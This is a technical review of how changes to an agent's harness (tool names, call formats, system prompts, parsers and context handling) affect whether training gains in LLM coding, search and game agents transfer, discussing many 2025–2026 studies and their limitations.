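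Measured as a share of each model's best score, the spread across harnesses narrows after training for some models and widens for others. The Qwen3-32B base model varies more than SERA and slightly more than Nex-N1, which were both trained from it. SWE-Lego varies more than its base, but only because of OpenCode. Without OpenCode, its spread is 29% of its best score, compared with 72% for the base model on the same three harnesses. Nebius is the clearest case of widening, from 49% to 59%.

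Neither scale is the correct one, so it is more useful to compare each fine-tuned model with its own base under the same harness. The fine-tuned model scored higher in eleven of the twelve such comparisons outside the OpenHands column. SWE-Lego gained 29.6 points under mini-swe-agent, more than the 23.6 it gained under OpenHands, its training harness. Nebius gained 24.5 points under OpenHands and 19.2 under Claude Code, but only 8.2 under OpenCode and 6.4 under mini-swe-agent. Fine-tuning usually helped under unfamiliar harnesses, but by very different amounts. That is a weaker claim than the paper's, and it differs from Peng and colleagues' 19.0% result, where the benefit disappeared entirely.

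The only score below the base model's is SWE-Lego's 8.4% under OpenCode, against 18.4%. OpenCode's parser couldn't read the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls, so in most runs the harness couldn't carry out any action. The score is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model can fix bugs. SERA and Nex-N1 at first scored zero under Claude Code because they had trained with contexts of 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with Claude Code's fixed output limit of 32,000. The researchers extended the models' usable context without retraining them, and the scores rose to the 33.4% and 50.8% in the table.

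The OpenHands column is also less uniform than it looks. Its scores for the four fine-tuned models all come from earlier publications, not new runs. SERA's 54.2% probably isn't an OpenHands score, since Shen and colleagues built their training data with SWE-agent. SERA achieved that score with a context of 64,000 tokens, and it scored 49.5% with 32,000.

The same paper also reports results for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a code-specialized model from the Qwen family, which scored 42.8% under Claude Code, 46.0% under OpenCode and 35.4% under mini-swe-agent. The spread of 10.6 points, or 23% of its best score, suggests that extensive training on code needn't produce a large spread. Its starting model and training data differ from those in the table, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but any general claim that fine-tuning widens the spread has to be consistent with this result.

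### The planning explanation

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to explicit and implicit planning. In explicit planning, the model writes out a plan before it acts. Implicit planning covers the model's habits throughout the task, such as how finely it divides the work, when it stops exploring and what it does after a failure. They reason that all four harnesses run a similar loop of actions and observations, so a model that works in one should be capable of working in the others but is unfamiliar with their planning conventions.

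Even if the reasoning about the shared loop is right, it doesn't single out planning. Tool formats, parsers and context handling also change between harnesses, and the paper acknowledges that its design doesn't isolate planning from them.

Its first experiment varied only the source of the plan. In every run, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct made the repairs inside Claude Code, with at most 100 turns.

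| Source of the plan | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The same model | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two figures for Opus differ in whether Claude Code could pass minor subtasks to other models. A good plan helps by up to 15 points, but the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing anything. A strong planner may therefore have found the faulty file and worked out the cause, giving the smaller model part of the solution as well as a way to organize its work.

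The experiment also used only one harness, so it can't explain a difference between harnesses. The paper notes that the 15-point gain is larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop from OpenHands to Claude Code, but seven of the eleven drops from the OpenHands column in the table above are larger than 15 points. A change can also raise a score without fixing what lowered it. If missing plans caused the gap, supplying one should help more under unfamiliar harnesses than under the training harness. A small check gives little support for this. When Nebius and Nex-N1 wrote their own plans first, their scores rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points under Claude Code and OpenCode, which doesn't make up most of Nebius's 13.9-point drop under OpenCode.

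The second experiment tried to train planning into the model. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, attempted issues inside Claude Code, first planning and then executing, and the researchers kept 576 successful trajectories. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on the planning phases alone and another on both phases. Under Claude Code, without a separate planning turn, the model scored 42.8% before fine-tuning, the plan-only copy scored 53.8%, and the copy trained on both phases scored 52.8%. When asked for a plan first, the plan-only copy scored 53.2% and the other copy 55.8%.

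According to Thangarajah and colleagues, the plan-only copy learned Claude Code's implicit conventions but not how to follow an explicit plan, while the other copy learned both. The results fit this explanation, although the two copies differ by only a few points. The large gain they share could also have a more general cause. The planning phases yielded 14,162 training examples, about 25 turns per trajectory, and much of this was probably reading and searching code with Claude Code's own tools. The plan-only copy may have improved because it practiced using those tools and finding bugs. The paper lists controls that would help separate these explanations, including training on execution alone, on an equal amount of text and on deliberately degraded plans.

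The researchers then tested the copy trained on both phases under two harnesses that weren't used in its training. The paper's headline gains of 3.4 points under OpenCode and 7.0 under mini-swe-agent compare the fine-tuned model with a planning turn to the original model without one, so they include any effect of the planning turn itself. The table below compares the models under matching conditions.

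| Harness | No planning turn, before and after training | With a planning turn, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training) | 42.8% → 52.8% (+10.0) | 48.2% → 55.8% (+7.6) |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% (+1.6) | 47.4% → 49.4% (+2.0) |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% (+3.8) | 37.2% → 42.4% (+5.2) |

Without a planning turn, about a sixth of the gain carried over to OpenCode and just under two fifths to mini-swe-agent. A gain of 1.6 points on 500 tasks is a net difference of eight issues. The paper concludes that the model learned a structural skill rather than memorizing its harness's conventions, because pure memorization would have lowered its scores under other harnesses. But a model can do both, and most of the gain measured under Claude Code did not carry over to the other harnesses.

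Under a newer version of Claude Code, the model also scored 54.6% without a planning turn and 57.2% with one. That version had updated tool definitions, so the fine-tuned model's performance at least did not drop after an ordinary product update. There is no score for the original model under the newer version, so the update itself could account for the small improvement over the older version.

### When the old harness did part of the work

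In the coding experiments, changing the harness mostly alters how an agent acts and what it sees, but a harness can also do part of the agent's reasoning. *Playing with Fire* studies this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must work out their hands from a limited number of hints. A harness can keep track of what each player knows and give the model this information, or leave the tracking to the model. An earlier study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, compared such setups, from a minimal prompt to one that guides the model through probabilistic reasoning.

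*Playing with Fire* trained models with reinforcement learning across three harnesses that differ in how much of the game state they reveal and how much reasoning they leave to the model. A 4-billion-parameter model made large gains under the information-rich harnesses it trained on, but the gains didn't transfer to a held-out harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one harness could also lower the model's performance on another harness in its training set.

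This failure looks different from SWE-Lego's under OpenCode. If a harness always supplies the deductions, the model can earn its reward without learning to make them. Under a harness that doesn't supply them, neither translating the model's output nor restoring a cue, as in the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, would help.

When a model with 120 billion parameters was trained in a comparable way, its gains transferred consistently to every held-out harness. This model played Hanabi better than the small model before training, and *Playing with Fire* concludes that prior competence at the task determines whether gains transfer. That is plausible, because a model that can already track the game would depend less on a harness that does so. But the two models also differ greatly in size. Teaching the small model to play well first, and then repeating the training, could separate the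 two factors.

In a further experiment, the researchers built FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 exercises in reconstructing what players know, on which the small model initially had almost no success. Training on these exercises didn't produce a tracking skill that transferred directly between harnesses, but it did improve the model's results on difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 15% to 37%, and then to 61% after more training on Hanabi. Training on FIREWORKS also made later learning faster. When the researchers rewarded tracking and move quality together, a model that had first trained on FIREWORKS reached the base model's reward level in about half as many steps. A test of immediate transfer may therefore not show a benefit that appears only when the model trains again.

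### Separating parse failures from lost skill

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) has enough measurements to partly separate these two causes. The researchers trained language models to build predictive models for data-science competitions. Some learned by SFT from Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 60 questions. Others learned by GRPO on 848 synthetic tasks, using ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning, action and observation. The researchers then tested the models on 62 new tasks under two harnesses not used in training, MLE-Agent and AIDE. The table gives the share of tasks on which a 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid submission.

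| Version | MLE-Agent | AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| SFT | 17.7% | 66.1% |
| GRPO | 83.9% | 77.4% |

The SFT version's sharp drop under MLE-Agent seems to come mainly from losing the ability to operate that harness. On the same tasks under AIDE, it did slightly better than the untrained model. The study also reports a rank score, which measures how each submission would have placed among human competitors. Under MLE-Agent, the average rank score fell from 29.12 to 7.34 after SFT. If invalid submissions count as zero, dividing each average by the share of valid submissions gives about 41 for both versions, so the SFT version's valid submissions were roughly as good as the untrained model's. This calculation is rough, because only 11 of the SFT version's submissions were valid and they may have been for easier tasks.

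Researchers can also look for intact skill by removing the harness. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) did this with SWE-agent-LM, a family of models fine-tuned for SWE-agent. The task was to write a missing method in Django, a Python web framework. The fine-tuned models beat the original model inside SWE-agent, but the 32-billion-parameter version had no advantage outside it. This suggests that fine-tuning improved that version's use of the harness more than its ability to write the method.

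The model scored 66.57 without a harness and 39.62 inside SWE-agent, where it had to find and open the relevant file and had only ten steps. With 75 steps, its score inside SWE-agent rose to 63.51. A low score caused by a short step limit can therefore be mistaken for a lack of skill, particularly when an agent needs its first few turns to learn how an unfamiliar harness works.

### Whether reinforcement learning transfers better

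The machine-learning engineering results seem to favor reinforcement learning over SFT. After GRPO through one harness, both the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models produced more valid submissions than their untrained versions under both MLE-Agent and AIDE. After SFT, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse under both, falling from 27.4% to 3.2% under MLE-Agent. In OpenForgeRL, another reinforcement learning project, training through a single harness also improved performance under other harnesses.

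A plausible reason for such a difference is that SFT also teaches the model another model's habits in one particular format, whereas reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts and may disturb its existing habits less. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain it here, because the researchers switched that penalty off.

But the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods. The GRPO models trained on 848 tasks, while the SFT models trained on runs from 60 questions. The GRPO reward also gave 0.3 out of 1 for producing a valid submission file, the same outcome that improved under other harnesses. SFT had no equivalent incentive. The small Hanabi model was trained with reinforcement learning too, and it didn't transfer, so that method alone doesn't guarantee transfer.

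What a model has learned before reinforcement learning may matter as much as the method. Peng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning under mini-swe-agent to one model fine-tuned on 512 trajectories and another fine-tuned on 107,000. The first improved by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6.7 points on a version covering other programming languages. The second improved by 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but declined slightly on the other languages. The experiment changed the tasks and not the harness, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer between harnesses. A direct test would train the same model by both methods, on the same tasks and through the same harness, and then report success rates and the share of rejected calls under a new harness.

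## A search habit that depends on the wording of the prompt

The coding experiments changed tools, parsers and context handling together, so a lower score could have several causes. CHART, the study by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the earlier evidence of cues, changes only the system prompt, which is its "harness". It keeps the search tools, call syntax and questions the same, and tracks one search habit as well as the success rate.

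In an earlier test of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train small language models in two text-based worlds, presenting the same information in four formats. Models trained on one format lost more than 30% of their success on some of the others. This may be because their internal states clustered by format. Different situations in the same format produced almost identical states, with a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation in two formats scored only about 0.4 to 0.55. Training on all four formats evened out the success rates but lowered the peak, and the states still clustered by format. The experiment shows how much a change of format can reduce success, but not which behavior the agent stopped producing.

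### One habit and 33 prompts

The habit in CHART is parallel search, which means sending several queries in one turn instead of waiting for each result. *W&D* (2026) found that parallel search improved research agents' results on three benchmarks and reduced the number of turns, partly because the agents could check more sources and recover from failed calls.

CHART does not directly reward parallel search, but searching in parallel helps the agent because its turns are limited. In the basic setup, the agent has five turns with up to five calls in each, and it forfeits its answer if it uses up the turns. An agent that sends one query at a time will sometimes run out of turns before it finds what it needs.

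To check that the habit was worth learning, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a model with the same budget of about 25 searches. The serial copy could make one call in each of 25 turns, and the parallel copy could make five calls in each of five turns. The parallel copy answered 51.3% of 150 questions correctly and the serial copy 47.3%, but a difference of six questions is weak evidence of better accuracy. The evidence that the parallel copy was more efficient is much stronger, since it averaged 2.5 turns against 10.9 and read less than half as much text.

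The main experiments use Qwen3-30B-A3B and a pool of 33 system prompts in four groups.

| Group | Prompts | What the prompts tell the model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10 | To search in parallel | Cue |
| Framework | 9 | To follow a familiar agent format, in which several actions can run at once | Cue |
| Implicit | 9 | To be efficient, without naming parallel search | Cue-free |
| Minimal | 5 | Almost nothing about strategy | Cue-free |

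The researchers kept another 12 prompts for testing only. Their main measure is the parallel rate, the share of turns in which the model sends more than one query. An average can hide that the habit is strong under some prompts and absent under others, so they also report coverage, the number of prompts in the pool under which the model has learned it.

The drop described earlier, from 91% under the single training prompt to 45% and 2% under others, matches the division between prompts with a cue and prompts without one. The model had mostly learned to search in parallel when the prompt contained a cue to do so. The untrained model could already search in parallel when instructed to, so the open question was whether training would make it do so by default.

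The sample explicit prompt includes an example of two calls in one reply and a note that they run together. The sample implicit prompt has an example of one call and no indication that more are possible. Removing the cue therefore also removes information about what the harness accepts, so a model that sends one query at a time under such a prompt isn't obviously making a mistake. Sending one query at a time is harder to excuse when an implicit prompt includes an instruction to batch queries, and prompts of this kind also count as cue-free.

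### Why a larger pool did not help

Zhang and colleagues tried training on more prompts, as domain randomization would suggest, but this did not remove the dependence on wording. They used fixed pools of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 33 prompts. None of the resulting models exceeded a parallel rate of 13% on cue-free prompts or 5% on the held-out ones, and none covered more than half of the full pool. The model trained on all 33 prompts ended with a lower parallel rate than the untrained model.

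The last result is the most surprising because the pool of 33 includes every cue-free prompt, so the model practiced under those prompts and still didn't learn to search in parallel there. A feature held constant in training can't explain this, since the training prompts were varied enough to distinguish a model that always searches in parallel from one that waits for a cue. *Harness-S* (2026) likewise found that GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses transferred less well than its own method.

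Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how GRPO learns. It can favor parallel search only when a group contains both parallel and serial attempts and the parallel ones earn more. A simplified calculation shows how this depends on the current parallel rate. Suppose each attempt is wholly parallel with probability *p* and wholly serial otherwise, with success rates *q*ₚ and *q*ₛ. The expected reward is

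*pq*ₚ + (1 − *p*)*q*ₛ,

and its slope with respect to the log-odds of searching in parallel is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*q*ₚ − *q*ₛ).

The slope is 0.24 times the difference in success at a parallel rate of 60%, 0.08 times at 91%, and 0.02 times at 2%. A small pool therefore loses most of its training signal once the model has learned the habit under its few prompts. In a large pool, many prompts start with a weak signal and each gets little practice. If 200 training steps are divided evenly, each prompt gets the equivalent of about six steps in a pool of 33 and about 67 in a pool of three.

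This account assumes that practice under one prompt does little for the others. If the habit carried over freely, dividing the practice among 33 prompts would hardly matter. The account explains why a model learns slowly from a large pool of prompts when habits carry over poorly, but not why they do. It also doesn't explain why the model ended below its starting point.

Experiments with much smaller models in a puzzle world suggest a possible reason for the decline. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer becomes the better choice after repeated failures. When the pretraining games showed the timely switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 GRPO runs learned it. GRPO also reduced the small probability that the models had given the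 hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. Serial search could displace parallel search in the same way under prompts where the agent rarely searches in parallel and often succeeds without it.

The same experiments suggest that 200 steps may be too few to rule out large pools. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. Runs also tended to learn the switch for all the rules or none of them. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules and 53 for all nine. If CHART's pools were near a similar threshold between learning and not learning, a single run could make a pool look much better or worse than it is. CHART's comparisons of training variants report one figure per variant, with no spread across repeated runs.

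Conflicting updates could also slow training on a mixed pool. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned models on several phrasings of the same instructions and found that, for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions. Averaging the updates canceled about a fifth of their size. However, this was supervised fine-tuning, and simple mixing still improved average accuracy, so conflicting updates alone are unlikely to explain CHART's result.

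Large fixed pools can work in at least one other setting. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 13 or 35 prompt templates while training small models on mathematics with a version of GRPO. With 13 templates, one model's best checkpoint answered 51.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 48.4% with ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was similar across templates. With 35 templates, another model reached 62.3%, compared with 56.5% with ordinary GRPO.

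Those runs lasted more than 1,000 steps and rewarded the model for following each template's format. Without the format rewards, the model mostly ignored the templates' instructions, and training collapsed at about step 1,500. CHART's fixed-pool runs were shorter and didn't directly reward the habit, so their failure doesn't show that fixed pools fail in general.

### Rotating the prompts

CHART, short for Curriculum Harness Rotation Training, keeps only a few prompts active at a time and replaces them as the model learns. With a window of three, it works as follows:

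1. Train the model with GRPO under three prompts.
2. Every 20 steps, measure its parallel rate on 50 questions per prompt.
3. Retire any active prompt whose rate has reached 85%.
4. Fill the empty place with an unretired prompt whose rate is near 60%, within a band from 40% to 80%.
5. Continue training and repeat.

The replacement rule keeps training where the slope in the calculation above is steep. A prompt with a rate near zero is not used until practice under other prompts raises its rate into the band. The measurements have an error of about 8 points, but they led to the same decision as a 150-question test for 32 of the 33 prompts at both checkpoints examined.

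After 200 steps, the model searched in parallel on 100% of turns under cue prompts, 65% under cue-free prompts and 89% under held-out ones. The covered prompts were all 19 cue prompts and 4 of the 14 cue-free ones, or 23 of 33 in total. The abstract's claim that the model learned parallel search on all harnesses is therefore too strong for this checkpoint. But the method had retired only 12 prompts by then, so at most 15 had ever been active. The model must have improved on at least eight of the covered prompts without training on them directly.

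The 89% is higher than the rate for the cue-free prompts in the pool, so the held-out prompts were evidently easier for this model. They weren't easy for every model, since the model trained on a fixed pool of three prompts searched in parallel on only 2% of held-out turns.

The habit partly carried over to a shopping task with a different search environment, where the parallel rate was 59%, compared with 17% for the fixed pool of three. Accuracy there was 43.7%, 5.6 points higher than with the best fixed pool.

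Rotation failed with a window of nine, which fits the dilution account, because each active prompt gets about a third of the practice it would get in a window of three. Stopping the rotation early also worked poorly. When the researchers froze the active prompts after 100 steps and trained for another 100, the parallel rate reached 85% on cue prompts but only 14% on cue-free prompts and 7% on held-out ones.

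Another variant retired a prompt as soon as a running estimate from the training attempts reached the threshold, instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. This reduced the held-out parallel rate to 7%, and only four prompts graduated. The result is harder to reconcile with the emphasis on contrast. Prompts in the standard version often climbed to 95% or higher before they left, so retiring them earlier should have kept more contrast in the active set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra practice consolidates the habit. If so, maintaining contrast is only part of why rotation works, and some practice with little contrast is useful too.

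### Parallel search and accuracy

Searching in parallel more often doesn't necessarily mean answering more questions correctly. The variants had these results on the held-out prompts:

| Training method | Parallel rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool of three | 2% | 49.6% |
| Rotation with random replacements | 8% | 30.6% |
| Rotation with early retirement | 7% | 37.2% |
| CHART with a window of three | 89% | 51.3% |

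Compared with the fixed pool, CHART raised the parallel rate by 87 points and accuracy by 1.7. The first three methods have similar parallel rates, but their accuracy differs by up to 19 points. Random replacement had poor accuracy, with little effect on the parallel rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did badly because it often selected prompts with parallel rates near zero, which gave the model little to consolidate.

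In a follow-up experiment, the researchers froze the trained models and searched for each one's best system prompt. On research questions, the untrained model scored 40.9% with its best prompt, and the model trained with a window of three scored 53.5%. Their rates of parallel search were 6% and 100%, so parallel search may explain much of that gain. On the shopping task, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 51.5% even though both models searched in parallel on every turn. The trained model made more tool calls there, mostly to check product details.

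Training also made accuracy less sensitive to the prompt. Across three shopping prompts, the untrained model's accuracy varied by 10.2 points and the rotation-trained model's by 4.0. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a fixed pool, so it can't show whether rotation caused the improvement or any training on search would have.

These results cover one habit in one model, with no changes to the tool interface. Claude Code wrote the 33 prompts, which include Chinese versions and several agent formats but may vary less than prompts from many different product teams would. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a prompt that steers the model toward serial search, but they left it out of training and testing, so it is unclear whether the trained model would still search serially when asked. A strong parallel default could cause errors in a harness that accepts only one call per turn.

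Other habits may depend less on the prompt. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks without using more authority than they required. The reward penalized excess authority directly, and training used one long prompt. The model succeeded without excess authority in 97.63% of attempts under that prompt and 97.39% under a one-line replacement. These figures come from the best of three training runs, but they show that a habit learned under a fixed prompt can persist after a large change in wording.

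The direct penalty plausibly explains the difference from CHART, where a serial search could still earn the reward if it found the answer. But on an unfamiliar benchmark, Tu and Tu's training had an effect only when the prompt asked for restraint. With the default prompt, the trained model chose tools with excessive privileges in 45.0% of cases and the untrained model in 45.2%. When the prompt asked for restraint, the rates were 37.9% and 41.2%.

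## Changing one part of the interface at a time

CHART changed only the system prompt. Researchers can also change other parts of a harness one at a time to find out which ones cause the losses that appear when the whole harness changes. For tool names and call formats, some experiments train a model under one version and test it under another. The studies of context management described below change the harness only after training, so they show how much context management matters but not whether training made the model depend on it.

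### Renamed tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as how far apart two addresses are or how much a ticket costs. The model had twelve tools, and most questions needed several calls in a row. They replaced the places' real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained one copy with SFT and another with GRPO.

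The researchers then changed one tool at a time on 880 test questions. They repeated each change for three tools, so most rows of the table give a range.

| Change at test time | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| Name replaced by a synonym | 24–30% | 75–82% | 88–92% |
| Small insertion in the name | 28–30% | 67–82% | 90–91% |
| Name replaced by a random identifier | 22–23% | 60–68% | 79–91% |
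| Familiar name given to a useless tool | 19–23% | 41–57% | 64–74% |

The smallest edits show how literally the SFT model could learn a tool's name. Adding "the" or "for" to a name lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. But when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, its accuracy fell from 82% to 67%, and its rate of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%. It was probably still writing the old name. A translator that maps old names to new ones would fix that kind of error.

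A translator wouldn't help with the misleading names. In that test, the familiar tool stayed on the list, but its description now gave it a different purpose, and a new tool with an unfamiliar name did the original job. The old distance tool, for example, returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. A model that called the old tool got a valid reply with a wrong answer and no error message.

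Calls to the old tool don't explain all of the drop in accuracy. When the misleading name belonged to the tool that looks up coordinates, the GRPO model almost never called it (0.14% of calls, against 7.62% for the SFT model), yet its accuracy still fell from 91% to 74%. Renaming the same tool with a synonym had not lowered its accuracy. The model also made fewer calls per question than usual, so it may have skipped a needed step.

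The untrained model has less accuracy to lose, so the share of accuracy kept is a fairer comparison than the drop in percentage points. With random identifiers, the untrained model kept 74–79% of its normal accuracy, the SFT model 73–83% and the GRPO model 87–100%. By this measure, SFT left the model about as sensitive to names as before, and GRPO made it less sensitive. With misleading names, the SFT model kept a smaller share than the untrained model for two of the three tools. Both trained models were still more accurate than the untrained one in every row.

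Lv and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to match names, while GRPO teaches it to read the descriptions by penalizing bad calls. But the names stayed the same during GRPO too, so the reward couldn't favor reading descriptions over matching names, and the penalty alone can't be the reason. GRPO also used a learning rate 30 times lower than SFT, which may have preserved more of the model's original tendency to read descriptions.

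They also report that robustness declines as training continues. In their detailed results, the decline is clearest for GRPO with misleading names, where the model kept 82–93% of its accuracy early in training and 70–80% at the end. The SFT model shows no steady decline after its first checkpoint.

Another experiment supports the idea that fixed names caused much of the SFT model's trouble. The researchers altered 30% of the SFT data and repeated the misleading-name test on the ticket-price tool, where ordinary SFT had lost 50% of its accuracy. The loss fell to 15% when the training data included rewritten names and descriptions, and to 4% when it also included unexpected feedback and unsolvable tasks. Unexpected feedback alone reduced the loss to 30%, so part of the improvement did not come from changing names.

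### New content and new call formats

A model may fail on a new benchmark because the tools are unfamiliar or because the format for calling them is. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. They then tested it on ACEBench, which has different tools, once in the call format used in training and once in ACEBench's own format.

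| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

With new content, the SFT model scored 7.5 points lower than the untrained model. When the format was also new, its score fell to zero. The model could still use many of the same tools in the training format, so the zero reflects its inability to use the new format more than a lack of skill with the tools.

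The GRPO row looks like the opposite result because GRPO training had collapsed. In the training format, the model had learned to open a tool call and then immediately end its turn without naming a tool. Under the new format this habit mostly disappeared, and the model scored about as well as it had before training. The row isn't evidence that reinforcement learning transfers well, since the model had gained nothing that could transfer. It does show that the training format can become a cue for faulty behavior, just as it can for a skill.

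Methods that mixed supervised examples into reinforcement learning fell between these extremes. The best of them on BFCL-V3 also trained the model on written reflections about its own attempts. It scored 25.8 on ACEBench in the training format and 12.0 in the new one. These results all come from one very small model, and every version scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in the new format, so the comparison depends on simpler tasks.

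The call format also affects how much a model learns. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained search agents either in a JSON-based format already familiar to their models or in an XML style defined in the system prompt. They tested each agent in the format it was trained in. With a reward for correct answers only, Qwen3-8B answered 49.5% of questions correctly in the JSON format and 42.4% in the XML style. The JSON format scored higher in six of eight comparisons across two models and four training methods. A base model without instruction tuning couldn't write JSON reliably enough to train in that format.

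One format can also be easier than another for models with no special training in either. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), letting models choose tools in ordinary language instead of structured calls raised accuracy from 69.9% to 85.3%, even with altered prompts and tool descriptions. A drop after a format change can therefore occur partly because the new format is harder. In the ACEBench experiment, the new format lowered the untrained model's score by 5.6 points and the SFT model's by 24.1, so difficulty explains only a small part of the SFT model's loss.

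### Observations in a new form

Lv and colleagues also changed the format of the returned results, which had little effect on either model's accuracy. The SFT model stayed at 82%, and the GRPO model fell by about a point. But the change was tiny. In their example, `{location: 116.35,40.22}` became `{location is 116.35,40.22}`. An agent could pass this test while depending heavily on other features of the format.

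The experiment by Mu and colleagues is a much harder test, since reversing the fields of each JSON observation eliminated most of their small web agent's success. Both experiments kept the tasks the same, so robustness to one change of format is weak evidence of robustness to another. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) applies a wider set of changes at inference, including vaguer key names, different naming conventions, prefixes on identifiers and broken JSON. Applying the same set to a model before and after training would show whether training made the model more fragile.

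Observations can also differ in content. In another test by Lv and colleagues, a tool returned a message that it was unavailable and named a replacement. SFT accuracy fell to 49–65%, while GRPO accuracy stayed at 89–90%. When the tool returned an error message without suggesting a replacement, SFT scored 46–61% and GRPO 54–76%.

A likely reason is that the SFT data came only from successful runs, in which every observation confirmed that the previous call had worked. A model trained on them could learn to continue its plan while making little use of the reply. In one transcript, the distance tool returned an error because it now required mode 3. The SFT model misinterpreted the message and called an unrelated tool, whereas the GRPO model repeated the call with the new mode. The GRPO model had encountered failed calls during training, though only with basic error codes.

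### A list of available actions

Some harnesses show the agent a list of valid actions on every turn. Researchers who compared five training environments found that agents trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text, transferred worst to other environments. The researchers suspected that these agents had come to rely on BabyAI's action list.

Stanford students tested this by training two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. They gave one copy the full list on every turn and the other only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. They then tested both copies in BabyAI, with and without the list, and in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks.

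| Training | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| With list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
| With examples only | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

The BabyAI columns give the clearer comparison because only the list changes. When the list was removed, the copy trained with it lost 0.048, about the same as the other copy (0.042) and less than the untrained model (0.085). If training had created a strong dependence on the list, the copy trained with it should have lost much more than the other copy.

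Unlike an arbitrary tool name, the list shows the agent which actions will work, though the agent can infer much of this from the observation. The copy trained without the list learned more slowly at first but caught up after about 200 of the 300 training steps, so the list seems to have helped early on without becoming necessary.

The ALFWorld scores are much weaker evidence. A score of 0.013 is about one success in 80 games, and the untrained model already scored that low. Scores could hardly fall any further, and the test could easily have missed a small benefit from either kind of training. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld also left the score at 0.013. The students concluded that the interface wasn't responsible for the failure to transfer, and that the agents had learned a strategy suited only to BabyAI. Their transcripts fit this account. In one, an agent looking for an apple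 picked up a potato and got stuck trying to use it. But because every condition scored near zero, the test can't rule out that the interface matters too.

In the BabyAI experiment, the students trained each version once and tested it on 50 games, where the standard error of a success rate near 0.3 is about 0.065. The gain from training was only 0.05, so the experiment can rule out a collapse without the list but not a modest dependence on it.

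### Context management and workflow

Fan and colleagues tested context management by changing the harness only at inference, so their tests show what the models needed during a run, but not whether a model trained with one context policy would struggle under another.

*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) removes parts from finished harnesses and tests them on NewtonBench, where agents run experiments to discover scientific laws. The researchers froze each harness and reran every task without its controller, the part that coordinates the work, and then without its memory and context management. Controllers generally helped. Memory and context management had small positive estimated effects for two models and a negative one for a third, but all three confidence intervals included zero. The controllers did different jobs in different harnesses, such as ordering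 the experiments, tracking progress or managing submissions, so their benefit isn't the effect of one fixed component.

The opposite approach is to build up from a minimal harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) does this for software engineering agents, adding a tool registry, context compression, explicit planning, subagents and optional skills. Adding parts in sequence can reveal combinations that work well together, but the apparent value of each part depends on which parts were added before it. For example, planning might help a bare harness but add nothing to one that already delegates work to subagents.

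*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of a coding harness using the same model weights. One gave the model its full history, while the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Task success differed between them, but because the second configuration made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context management.

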